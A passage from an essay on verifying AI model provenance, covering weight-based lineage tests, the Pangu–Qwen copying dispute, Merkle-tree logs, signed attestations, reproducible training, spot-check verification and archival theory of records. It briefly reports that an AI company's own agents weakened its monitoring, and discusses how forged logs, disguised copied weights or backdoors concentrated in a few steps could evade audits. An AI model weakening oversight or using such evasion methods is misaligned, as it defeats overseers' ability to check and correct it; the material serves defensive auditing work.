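Within one organisation, a records system would list each training run in the event histories of both the dataset and the model, so the person who found the images could see every run that had used the dataset. LAION-5B's users were spread across the world and shared no such system, so the only way to find their models was through what each developer had declared.

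Even good habits would leave large gaps in such a search. One family that Laufer and colleagues describe, built on a model from IBM, spans five generations. If 70% of developers named the parent of their model, and did so independently of each other, the chance of tracing a fifth-generation model back to the first would be

$$0.7^4 \approx 24\%$$

The dataset was also a list of links and captions, and each developer downloaded the images separately. Some links would have stopped working by the time a particular developer tried them, so a hash of the list would identify the dataset but not the images a given model was trained on.

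The recommendation also leaves open what to do about distilled models. A model distilled from Stable Diffusion might have been trained only on images that Stable Diffusion generated, and on none from the dataset. Whoever applies the recommendation has to decide whether it covers that model, and can do so only if the record shows how the model was derived from Stable Diffusion. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) told its annotators to count a model as derived only if it took another model's weights, which excludes models trained only on another model's outputs.

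### Working out ancestry from the weights

Comparing weights may reveal a model's parents even if nobody recorded them. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model's weights stay close to those of its base, whereas the weights of two models trained from different random starting weights have little in common.

The first methods reconstructed whole families at once. MoTHer (2024) links the models in a related collection whose weights are closest. It then identifies the parent in each linked pair using kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain, on the assumption that kurtosis changes steadily in one direction as training continues (*Witness Overlap* (2026) summarises the method and proposes another way to identify the parent). The resulting tree gives each model one parent, so it can't represent merges. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees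 via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (November 2026) also assumes that each model has one parent, and that no generations are missing. Judging by the Hugging Face figures, the second assumption will often fail.

Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, ask a narrower question: do two given models share an ancestor? Their method relies on the fact that most language models consist of a stack of blocks, each of which adds a correction to the numbers it receives. A typical block multiplies its input by one matrix of weights, $W_{\text{in}}$, applies a simple function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, $W_{\text{out}}$. The test goes as follows:

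1. For each block, multiply the two matrices to get $M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, a square matrix of width $d$.
2. Split the product into two parts, $M = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}I + E$, where $\operatorname{tr}(M)$ is the sum of the diagonal and $I$ is the identity matrix. Training produces the first part in any model of this design, related or not, so discard it and keep $E$.
3. Scale each $E$ to length 1. This is the block's signature.
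4. Compare every signature in one model with every signature in the other. Identical signatures score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.
5. Pair up the blocks in the way that gives the highest total, and average the scores of the pairs.
6. Compute the same average for models that are known to be independent. If the suspect scores higher than all of them, call it related.

Someone who wants to disguise a copied model can shuffle the units inside each block without changing what the model does. This defeats a direct comparison of weights, which lost about 95% of its signal in tests on public models. It has no effect on the signature, because a shuffle $P$ cancels out in the product:

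$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})(PW_{\text{in}}) = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$$

The method made no errors on 45 pairs of small language models. The lowest score for a related pair was 0.855, after the team had removed 70% of the weights, and the highest for an unrelated pair was 0.004. Among public models, two fine-tunes of Llama 2 scored above 0.99 against the original. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training Llama 2 much further, scored 0.336. Seven independent models with the same layout scored at most 0.0004.

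These results do not establish an error rate, and Thakur and Khoury do not claim that they do. All the small models in the benchmark derive from eight originals, so the 45 pairs are far from independent. By their formula, a comparison with $n$ independent models cannot give a p-value (the probability of so high a score by chance) below $1/(n+1)$. With seven independent models, the minimum is 1 in 8. The gap between 0.336 and 0.0004 is more persuasive than a p-value of 1 in 8 suggests, but courts and regulators tend to ask for the p-value.

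The score is also the same in both directions, so a tester cannot use it to tell which model came first. Both models must have the same depth and width, and the tester needs both sets of weights, which rules out most commercial models. A determined adversary can hide the link, but in an experiment on small networks, pushing the score reliably below the threshold made the model's error 12% worse.

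Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can sometimes identify which models went into a merge and in what shares. Since a merge is roughly a weighted average, the tool samples weights from the merged model and its possible parents and solves for the shares. For Monarch-7B, whose developer had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The tool considers only the candidates that the user supplies. In one case, where the list lacked the true parent, it gave a grandparent a share of 0.44.

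They consider a false accusation worse than a missed link, and set their thresholds accordingly. The tool made no false matches in 107 comparisons. Even if the comparisons were independent, the true false-match rate could still be nearly 3%, which would produce many false accusations on a site with millions of models.

None of these weight tests can detect distillation. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment, students scored 0.002 against their own teachers, no higher than unrelated models did. For a distilled model, the developer's records may be the only good evidence of descent.

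### Pangu and Qwen

On 30 June 2025 the Chinese company Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed in an analysis on GitHub that Huawei had derived the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from its competitor Alibaba.

HonestAGI measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer, and the resulting layer-by-layer curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927. Readers argued about this number for days, according to Bin Adil and Aamir, until they could compare it with the figures for unrelated models, roughly 0.3 to 0.7. HonestAGI also pointed to a line in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost. A former employee separately claimed that Pangu reused elements of Qwen, according to a press digest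 in ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025).

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its architecture contained important innovations, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The Decoder reported that Huawei said it trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

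The copyright line is weak evidence about the weights, because Huawei could have reused Alibaba's code and still trained its own model. The correlation is stronger evidence, but the figures for unrelated models came from the same anonymous group, and its analysis soon disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the numbers.

Huawei's records could have settled the matter more directly than either argument. The first checkpoints of a model trained from random weights produce gibberish, while those of a model that starts from Qwen's weights would normally perform much better. Press accounts of Huawei's denial do not mention any early checkpoints. If the company had presented some, critics would still have wanted evidence that they came from the start of that run, such as a statement signed at the time.

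## Whether an outsider can verify the record

If Huawei had answered its critics with early Pangu checkpoints and a log of the training run, an outsider would have had to check that the files were unchanged, that the log was unchanged, and that the log was accurate when it was written. Each check needs different tools, and people can easily mistake proof of the first two for proof of the third.

| Claim | Tool that supports it | What remains open |
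|---|---|---|
| The file is unchanged | Hash and signature | How the developer made the file |
| The log is unchanged | Merkle-tree log, with copies of its root held outside | False entries and events nobody logged |
| The log is true | Repeating training steps, or hardware that reports what it ran | Steps nobody repeats, and tampering with the hardware |

### Hashes and signatures

The common hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, so anyone who downloads a checkpoint can compute its hash and compare it with the one the developer published. The comparison reveals a damaged or substituted file, unless an attacker has replaced the published hash too.

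A signature protects against that. The developer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with the checkpoint's hash to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the checkpoint. A valid signature shows that somebody who held the private key signed this exact file.

A signature doesn't show when a checkpoint was signed. Huawei could have signed a checkpoint in July 2025 and written a date from 2024 beside the signature. To establish the date, someone outside the company must have received the checkpoint's hash at the time.

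### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

MoReq2010 forbids users to alter events, but an outsider still has to trust the software and the engineers who run its database. A log built as a Merkle tree, a structure devised by the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, needs less trust. The software hashes every event, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until only one hash is left:

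$$h_{\text{parent}} = H(h_{\text{left}} \,\|\, h_{\text{right}})$$

Here $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins the two hashes end to end. The last hash, called the root, depends on every event. If someone changed the learning rate in event 5 of the invented run, that event's hash would change, as would each hash above it, up to the root. A laboratory that had already sent the root to outsiders could not produce an edited log that matched it.

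An outsider can also check one event without seeing the others. She hashes the event, combines the result with the neighbouring hash at each level, and sees whether she arrives at the root. Because each level has half as many hashes as the one below, a log of a million events needs

$$\lceil \log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \rceil = 20 \text{ hashes}, \qquad 20 \times 32 = 640 \text{ bytes}$$

For a billion events, the proof grows to only 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A similar short proof shows that today's log begins with all of last month's events in the same order. Outsiders can therefore test whether the log is append-only, because an operator who removes or reorders old events will fail the check.

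A dishonest operator could keep two logs and send the root of one to a regulator and the root of the other to customers. Each log would pass every check on its own, so the recipients would have to compare their roots to discover the deception.

The tree cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the night agent had halved the learning rate without creating an event, the laboratory would have built a valid tree from the other 18 events, and every proof would have succeeded. The tree also preserves false entries, as any protection against tampering does.

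### Signed statements about training

Software engineers already sign statements about how they made a program. They can use the in-toto framework, which calls these statements attestations. Each attestation identifies a file by its hash and makes a claim about it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of protection for the systems that build software. Sigstore is a signing service that ties each signature to an identity, such as an email account, and records it in a public Merkle-tree log.

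Tan and colleagues apply these tools to models. A developer would write its training claims as in-toto attestations, sign them through Sigstore and attach them to the checkpoint's hash, so that nobody could present them as claims about another file. A second set, the release claims, covers the file format, any code inside the file, the results of security scans and the permissions the model needs. They give SLSA a smaller role, listing it as good practice for build systems but finding that it largely overlooks the origin of training data.

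The gate enforces what software can check. In the worked example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the file, quarantines it and lists the missing evidence. A signed checkpoint in a safe format could pass, even if its list of datasets was false.

The planned evaluation measures coverage, the share of steps in a set of attacks that trigger at least one of the gate's rules. This would be a useful test of the rules, but it would not measure how often a signed training claim is wrong.

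Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA only move trust from the file to whoever signs for it. An attacker who controls a training cluster can produce a backdoored model with valid attestations. In a similar attack on ordinary software in early 2026, attackers compromised the release pipeline of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models, and published a version that stole cloud credentials. The legitimate build system attested to that version.

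### Why a second run gives different weights

With ordinary software, an outsider can often test such a statement by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. If the hashes differ, something is wrong. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that this test fails for models, because even an honest repeat of a training run usually gives different weights. A different hash therefore doesn't show that the statement is false.

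The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of an addition can affect the result. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DASH*, give this example in 32-bit arithmetic:

$$(10^8 + 10^{-6}) - 10^8 = 0, \qquad (10^8 - 10^8) + 10^{-6} = 10^{-6}$$

A small number can be lost when it is added to a much larger one, so the order of addition can change the total. During training, hundreds of processors on one chip calculate parts of the same gradient and add them in whatever order they finish, which varies from run to run. The resulting differences are tiny at first, but they can grow because each step starts from the weights the previous one produced. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such effects end as meaningfully different models, and a retrained model may get examples wrong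 that the original got right.

Recording the random seed is not enough either, because different chips can generate different numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a test of a common random-number function on five models of graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip most developers use for training. All five produced identical lists of up to 40,960 numbers, but in lists of 40,961, the oldest chip's output differed from the rest.

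### Repeatable training and its price

Developers can remove these differences if they accept slower training. Qiang and colleagues studied attention, the operation that relates each token to the others. A widely used attention program has a deterministic mode, which makes processors add their results in a fixed order. This reduces the speed of the backward pass, which calculates gradients, by up to 37.9%. Better scheduling made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster. Most other operations lose little speed when made deterministic.

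*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a frontier model, describes deterministic calculations throughout training. Each processor writes to its own area of memory, and the software then adds the results in a fixed order. DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal, although the section describing this method gives no overall figure. It chose this method mainly because engineers can trace a sudden jump in the loss much more easily if they can repeat the run exactly. A developer may therefore accept the overhead of repeatable training without any interest in provenance.

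Reproducing a reinforcement learning run also requires the model to generate the same answers again. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that an early method for repeatable text generation reduced throughput by about 61.5%. A later version cut that reduction to about 34%, and its developers extended it to fully reproducible reinforcement learning.

Determinism in this sense guarantees the same result only on the same kind of machine, and few outsiders have a cluster like a frontier developer's. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, which requires the same bits on different hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.61 billion parameters and published its data, code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer and compare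 the result with the published hash.

To make this work, the team fixed the order of every sum and matched the rounding rules of the least capable chip. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence. The order of the data does not depend on the number of machines, so one computer can process the batches that 48 GPUs originally shared.

The price was high. These are the team's speeds on 48 GPUs, with the slowdown calculated from them:

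| Training software | Tokens per second | Times slower than standard |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 16-bit | 1,136,000 | 1 |
| Reproducible, 16-bit | 129,100 | 8.8 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit | 217,500 | 5.2 |
| Reproducible, 8-bit, with a hash at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 |

Donaghy and colleagues estimate that the method needs about five times the computing resources of standard software, excluding the hashing used in the released run. They expect to remove most of the hashing overhead by doing it on the GPUs. The less precise 8-bit arithmetic also made the model's predictions somewhat worse than those of a 16-bit version trained on the same data.

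Checking the run takes a long time too. Each step covers 4.7 million tokens, which would take a single GPU about 15 minutes at the per-GPU speed the team measured on an eight-GPU machine. The run used roughly 400 billion tokens, or about 85,000 steps, so one GPU would need nearly two and a half years to repeat the run. Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will each check a few steps.

If they cover every step, they will have shown that the published data and code produced these weights with nothing else added, which no signature can show. They will still depend on Gensyn's arithmetic library, which the company describes as proprietary.

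Cesarano and Monperrus are right about ordinary runs, but the obstacle is the extra computing time, and *OPEN-1B* shows that developers can overcome it at a small scale. A sevenfold slowdown would be prohibitive for a frontier model. A compromise that slows training less is to train deterministically, as DeepSeek does, and let an auditor repeat selected steps on the developer's own machines. The auditor would then have to make sure that those machines repeat the work instead of returning the stored answer.

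### Repeating only part of a run

Auditors can also check short stretches of training and accept small differences in the results. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the developer saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats some of these stretches and accepts the run if the resulting weights are close enough to the saved ones. Later researchers found ways to forge logs that pass this check with less computation than honest training requires, as Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *SciCheck*.

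SciCheck builds on the same idea and tries to make forgery harder:

1. The trainer posts a blueprint of the planned run to a shared ledger before training starts. It fixes the data, model design, settings and procedure.
2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every 50 steps. After each pass through the data, the ledger receives the Merkle root of the latest checkpoints.
3. A random draw that nobody could have predicted selects 10 of the 50-step segments.
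4. The verifier starts from the saved checkpoint, repeats each selected segment with the recorded batches and measures the error.

If the segment started at weights $w$, the trainer recorded $w'$ at the end and the verifier arrived at $\hat{w}$, the error is

$$e = \frac{\|\hat{w} - w'\|}{\|\hat{w} - w\|}$$

The error is the distance between the two end points divided by the distance the weights moved. Rounding differences have little time to grow over 50 steps, so an honestly reported segment should have a small error. If the trainer never computed the segment and filled it with a copy of an old checkpoint, the error is 1.

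SciCheck also has a statistical judge, a program that compares the gradients the trainer reports with those from a complete run by the verifier. The judge added little when Nguyen and colleagues tested 2,700 runs of three kinds of small network. The repeated segments alone did as well as both checks together on two kinds of network and slightly better on the third. None of the detectors they tried flagged forged statistics copied from genuine training.

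The full system caught every run in which the trainer had tampered with gradients or labels throughout. It wrongly rejected no honest runs for two of the networks and 4.4% for the third. Partly invented runs were harder to catch. If a share $s$ of the segments is fake and the verifier checks $k$ of them, the chance of missing every fake is at most

$$(1-s)^k, \qquad \text{for example } 0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$$

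In the experiments, between 31% and 47% of runs passed when a tenth of the training was fabricated, and none passed when half was. Checking 29 segments instead of 10 should catch at least 95% of runs in which a tenth of the training is fabricated.

The check is much less likely to catch a backdoor planted in a single segment, because the verifier would have selected that segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger or test the check against forgers who adapt to it. As described, SciCheck also does not require the segments to form one continuous run that ends with the submitted model, although comparing hashes where segments meet would fix this.

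Verification takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as training the model again, and the statistical judge uses nearly all of it. Repeating the segments takes less than 1.5 seconds. A larger system could reasonably drop the judge, but nobody knows whether the error threshold would work at scale. The largest network tested had about 500,000 parameters, roughly a millionth of Marin's 535 billion.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) worked with models of up to two billion parameters. In their method, software running alongside the training program signs a record of every step in an append-only chain. Each record includes hashes of the data and optimizer state and a compact fingerprint of the weights. The software also immediately repeats about 1% of the steps, so the outsider doesn't have to train anything. On the two-billion-parameter model, this added at most 19% to training time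 and 11% to memory use.

Liu and Sharma report that they almost always detected undeclared data in amounts large enough to poison a model, but their tests spread that data evenly over the run. If a verifier repeats 1% of the steps, a trainer who cheats in 300 steps has a 95% chance of being caught, while one who concentrates the cheating in five steps has a 5% chance. This calculation doesn't show whether such a brief exposure could leave a lasting backdoor.

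The practical version also assumes that the trainer cannot forge or extract the disguised program that signs the records, even though it runs on the trainer's own computers. Liu and Sharma built this version for an academic leaderboard, where that assumption may be reasonable, but a frontier laboratory has more skilled engineers and much more to gain.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this assumption by showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs. Liu and Sharma mention one system that takes just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million parameters. *OVIG* (2026) still finds that such proofs require too much computation for routine training of large models.

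### Hardware that reports what it ran

Hardware attestation lets an outsider who trusts a chip's manufacturer know which program ran. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter through software. The processor hashes the program when it loads and signs the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) applies hardware attestation to training. Its program hashes the starting model, data, settings and finished model, and the hardware signs the results together with evidence about the GPU. The outsider receives hashes instead of the data, which makes the method attractive to companies that want to keep their data secret.

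The extra measurements added very little time. Training GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, on one Nvidia H100 took about 402 minutes with or without them if all the data fitted in protected memory. Reading the data from disk and hashing each item as it was loaded added 24 minutes. Fine-tuning models with up to 8 billion parameters had an overhead of less than 3%.

For data on disk, the hash does not depend on the order in which the program read the items. This is convenient because training software shuffles its data, but the final weights do depend on that order. The attestation therefore identifies a run's inputs but does not contain enough information to repeat the run.

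A frontier cluster has far more than one GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that supports attestation for several GPUs in one machine, with encrypted links between them. But *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train today's large models inside such protection. It proposes training on ordinary hardware, saving hashes of intermediate states, and later repeating selected parts inside a protected processor. This combines the spot-check with attestation without showing the outsider the weights.

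Physical access is a harder problem. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that users also have to trust the cloud operator to guard the machines. That trust may be acceptable when a hospital rents computers from a cloud company, but when a developer trains in its own data centre, the party under examination is also the one guarding the machines.

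*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses FlexHEG, a design that adds a second processor in a tamper-proof case. This processor would record the training, and it would destroy its own keys if someone opened the case. In principle, the design could support negative claims, such as that a developer did not perform a certain kind of training. The paper rates it as still needing research and development.

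### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot made a negative claim of this kind when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse, and that this had lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

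The lower score is consistent with the claim but doesn't confirm it, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests can also lower such a score. The remaining 81% might come from general programming skill or from attack material that the filter missed. Moonshot has since published the weights, so anyone can repeat the test, but the weights don't include a list of the training data.

To confirm the claim, an outsider would need a record with four parts:

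1. The filter, including its written definition of cyberattack material, with a hash that somebody outside Moonshot received before training.
2. A Merkle tree of all the documents that passed the filter, with its root sent out at the same time.
3. A hash of the data for every training step, computed by the training program as it read the files. This would have caught the error in Marin's Bison run.
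4. The same records for every ancestor of the model, and for any other model whose output went into the training data. If K3.1 Pro started from an earlier Kimi checkpoint, it may have learned from attack material before Moonshot applied the filter.

With this record, Moonshot could prove that a particular document was absent. If the tree lists document hashes in numerical order, the company only has to reveal the two adjacent hashes between which the missing one would fall. The proof covers only exact copies, because a hacking tutorial with one comma changed has a different hash.

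Moonshot's claim concerns a whole category, so somebody has to examine the documents. An auditor could draw a random sample from the tree. If she reads 30,000 documents and finds no attack material, she can be 95% confident that it makes up less than about

$$\frac{3}{30{,}000} = 0.01\%$$

of the collection. In a billion documents, that would still leave room for 100,000 hacking tutorials. She could instead run her own classifier over everything, and would then depend on how many tutorials the classifier misses.

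Moonshot may refuse to hand over the training data, which would also limit Liu and Sharma's system. For a model with public weights and private data, the system offers protection against undeclared additions. To detect a false claim that something was left out, the verifier also needs the training data.

Attested hardware may offer a way around this. Chantasantitam and colleagues also used theirs to certify statistics about a dataset without revealing it. Moonshot could run an auditor's classifier in the same way and publish a signed count of the documents it flagged. In their test, certifying a simple statistic took 577 minutes instead of 332 when the program read the data from disk. The dataset was about 5 gigabytes of books, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model's training data.

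### Who keeps the log

A log is weak evidence if only the company it describes keeps it. The company decides what to record and can rewrite the whole log, including its hashes, if nobody else has a copy of the root hash. In October 2026, ABC News reported OpenAI's disclosure that its own agents had weakened the company's monitoring. Even an honest company therefore has reason to keep its logs where the systems they describe can't access them.

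The least demanding form of independent custody is to send the log's root to several outside organisations every day. Each root is 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the events. The developer then cannot change an old entry without contradicting the roots those organisations hold. But it can still refuse to open the log or say the log is lost, and a custodian who has only roots cannot supply the missing events.

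An outside custodian can verify the record if it holds a complete copy. To protect the contents, the developer could encrypt the copy and divide the key among itself, the custodian and a court, so that any two of them could decrypt the copy together. The custodian would also need to receive the record of each event as it happens, because a delay would give the developer time to leave out unfavorable events.

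Outside custody does not reveal unlogged runs either, but a custodian who also sees how much computing the cluster performed can calculate an upper limit on their size. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes this argument for proof-of-training, which it lists as a research priority. If a developer has 10,000 GPUs and its log accounts for 98% of their work over 90 days, the other 2% is 18,000 GPU-days. That is too little to pretrain a frontier model, but it is enough to repeat the whole *OPEN-1B* run 13 times and far more than a small fine-tune on customers' conversations would need.

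Developers can object that a complete training log is one of their most valuable secrets. It shows which data mixtures worked and which expensive experiments failed, so a competitor could save months by reading it. A custodian that kept such logs for several companies would also be an obvious target for thieves. The competitive harm is a strong argument against publishing the logs, and the risk of theft is a reasonable one against storing them all in one place.

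Confidentiality is a much weaker objection to depositing hashes, if the developer prepares them properly. Developers choose learning rates from a fairly small set of plausible values, so a competitor who obtained the hash of one could hash each value until one matched. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this. The developer keeps the number secret unless it has to disclose that entry. Outsiders may still learn how many events there were and when they happened, unless the developer sends its roots on a fixed schedule.

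Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to checking whether the log is true, because someone has to repeat steps with the real data and weights. An auditor could do this on the developer's premises under a confidentiality agreement, much as financial auditors work with private accounts. Secure hardware could eventually reduce what the auditor sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions one early trial in which such hardware helped keep both the test and the model confidential, but the model was small.

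None of these arrangements works retroactively. If Anthropic deposited the root of its training log tomorrow, Mestre could be sure that nobody changed the log after that date, but he would still have to take the company's word for what happened to it before.

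## Models that keep changing and the requirement of fixed content

A hash or a repeated training step can only confirm something that has stopped changing. Records managers work under the same limit, which they call fixed content. Once somebody has set a record aside, its content must stay complete and unaltered. Many live systems, including some AI products, never have fixed content. Archivists argued about such systems twenty years ago, and most of their argument applies to models.

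### What a digital record needs

The InterPARES project spent its first phase, from 1999 to 2001, on databases and document management systems. Duranti and Thibodeau (2006), in *The Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Environments*, list six characteristics that the project required of an electronic record. The approved checkpoint from step 6,000 of the invented training run could have all of them:

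| Requirement | The approved checkpoint |
|---|---|
| A fixed form, so that software can present it as it was when somebody set it aside | The same loading program produces the same model |
| Unchangeable content | A locked file with a recorded hash |
| Explicit links to other records | Identifiers of the run, the starting checkpoint and the test results |
| An identifiable administrative context | The laboratory's release procedure |
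| An author, a writer and an addressee | The laboratory, Mehta and Holt |
| An action that the record takes part in or supports | Holt's decision to approve the checkpoint |

The author issues a record, the writer decides its wording, and the addressee is the person it is for. Duranti and Thibodeau reserve all three roles for people, so the program that computed these weights can't fill any of them. When a cash machine records a withdrawal, they treat the bank staff who set up the procedure as the writers. By the same reasoning, Mehta is the writer here because Mehta chose the settings.

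As under ISO's definition, the bytes alone do not make a checkpoint file a record, so an identical copy in an engineer's scratch folder would be just a file. InterPARES examined 22 working systems and found records in only 12, mainly because the others lacked fixed form or stable content.

A record can keep its fixed form even when its bits change. If an archivist merges the five word-processing files of a report into one PDF, Duranti and Thibodeau still count it as the same record if it displays the same document. This tolerance is riskier with models. Changing the file format can leave every weight equal, but quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory and time, can change the model's answers. Cesarano and Monperrus note that the quantized model often keeps the original's name. A quantized copy should therefore be a new record, with its own hash and a link to the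 original model.

### VanMap, a live system without records

In 1999 the City of Vancouver gave its staff an online map called VanMap. By January 2007 it had 260 layers, including zoning districts, sewers, fire hydrants and business licences, which users could overlay in any combination. Dingwall, Marciano and colleagues explain in *From Data to Records* that new data usually overwrote the old. When the city redrew a zoning district, for example, the new boundary replaced the old one in VanMap.

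VanMap could calculate how tall a building could be without blocking the view of the mountains. Suppose a planner used it in March to approve a tower, and a colleague updated the data for that site in May. If a neighbour sued in June, the planner could not show what the map had displayed in March. Staff sometimes printed a map or saved one to a shared drive, but the city had few formal procedures for keeping such copies.

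Hackett (2005), in *Domain 3 Research Questions*, analysed VanMap for the second phase of InterPARES and classed the staff version as "data only". That version had no stable content, and nothing linked it to the decisions people based on it. Hackett nevertheless judged the data accurate because authorised staff entered it under controlled procedures. Those procedures did not preserve earlier values, so deliberate tampering would have been hard to trace.

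VanMap resembled many other business systems. The International Council on Archives' *Principles and Functional Requirements for Records in Electronic Office Environments* (2008) describes business systems in general as holding current data that users constantly update, and warns that organisations come to depend on them as their only evidence of what they did. A developer that overwrote a single file of weights each time it trained the model further would be in the same position as Vancouver.

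### Stored, manifested and enabling records

Few interactive systems overwrite as much as VanMap did, so Duranti and Thibodeau looked for the parts of these systems that could still be records. They distinguish the stored record, the digital object the system keeps, from the manifested record, what the system presents to a person or another program.

Duranti and Thibodeau do not accept an online shop's page as a record, because the customer's input changes it with every click. The catalogue behind the page can be a record, since the clicks only select from the stored product data and display rules. If the clicks also altered the stored data, the catalogue would not qualify either.

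They found a precedent in medieval Europe, where notaries were so busy that they stopped writing out complete deeds. A notary noted the names, date and property on the corner of a parchment and filed it. A separate book of formulas contained the standard wording for each type of deed. If an heir later needed the deed, the notary wrote it out in full by combining the note with the formula. People trusted this system so much that they rarely asked for the full text.

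A developer could treat a model's answers in the same way. The weights and the software that runs them correspond to the book of formulas, and the prompt, settings and random seed correspond to the note. The developer could use both to reproduce an answer, as long as the arithmetic was repeatable. This would save at most a few kilobytes of storage per answer, and reproducing the answer would take a large computer.

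Duranti and Thibodeau also describe enabling records, which function by being run. A musical score is an instructive record, because a person reads it and then acts, while the code that lets an instrument interact with a computer is an enabling record. They concede that people do not usually think of software as a record, but they count it as one if somebody created it to carry out one particular activity and kept it as the residue of that activity.

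A checkpoint is an enabling record in this sense, as well as evidence of the training that produced it. It is useless in printed form, and it needs the system it was made for or one that works identically. Duranti and Thibodeau expect that once a program is out of use, people will translate it from machine code into readable text to find out what it did. Nobody can do this with a checkpoint's weights, so if an archive kept neither the test results nor a computer able to run the checkpoint, nobody could find out what the model did.

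### Random sampling and bounded variability

Archivists allow a record to vary within limits set by fixed rules, which is called bounded variability. The record's appearance can change, so a table of statistics that a reader can also view as a pie chart is still one record.

Language models vary for a different reason. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

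$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

It then draws one token at random. A higher temperature $T$ spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 1, and 87%, 12% and 2% at 0.5. The weights and the rule stay fixed, but two people who ask the same question may get different answers.

This could reasonably be called bounded variability. In *Concept of Record in Interactive, Experiential and Dynamic Digital Environments*, Preston (2006) accepts variation that does not compromise the essence of the record or its author's intent, and developers intend their models to vary. The InterPARES researchers Duranti and Thibodeau saw limits to the variability of *Waking Dream*, a multimedia theatre piece that differed each night because the performers remixed the sounds beforehand and one dancer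 controlled the video. The piece always needed exactly two dancers and a set stock of sounds and images. Duranti and Thibodeau accept the documents that make such a performance possible as records, and frozen weights could qualify as records on the same grounds.

The case against is strongest in the definition that Duranti (2007), in *The InterPARES 2 Project (2002–2007)*, gives. She requires that the same query or interaction always generate the same result. Random sampling fails this unless the system records the seed and reuses it. The limits are also very loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible answers of 500 tokens is

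$$100{,}000^{500} = 10^{2{,}500}$$

A catalogue selects from pages that somebody wrote and stored, whereas nobody has stored or seen most of these answers.

Even a recorded seed may not be enough to fix a model's output because, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, the program that runs the model can alter its numerical results even when the checkpoint is the same. A rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and everything it writes after that point may change. Duranti and Thibodeau excuse differences such as viewing a letter in a wider window as a side effect of technology, but those differences don't change the words.

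Treating the weights and the answers separately resolves most of the disagreement. Frozen weights have fixed content even when their output varies, so they can be a stored record, and a model's provenance concerns its weights. Fixed weights alone do not make the answers records. Duranti and Thibodeau reached a similar conclusion about an online atlas of Antarctica. Two users who made the same choices would see the same map, but the system did not record the date, the addressee or the reason for the request, so the maps were not records. A bank that relies on a model's answer should save that answer with its date and purpose, rather than assume the model can generate it again.

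### When inputs change the weights

A model that learns while people use it is much harder to fit into this scheme. Suppose a company runs a customer-service model with 70 billion weights and updates it after every 100 conversations. At 5,000 conversations an hour, the company overwrites the weights 50 times an hour, or 1,200 times a day.

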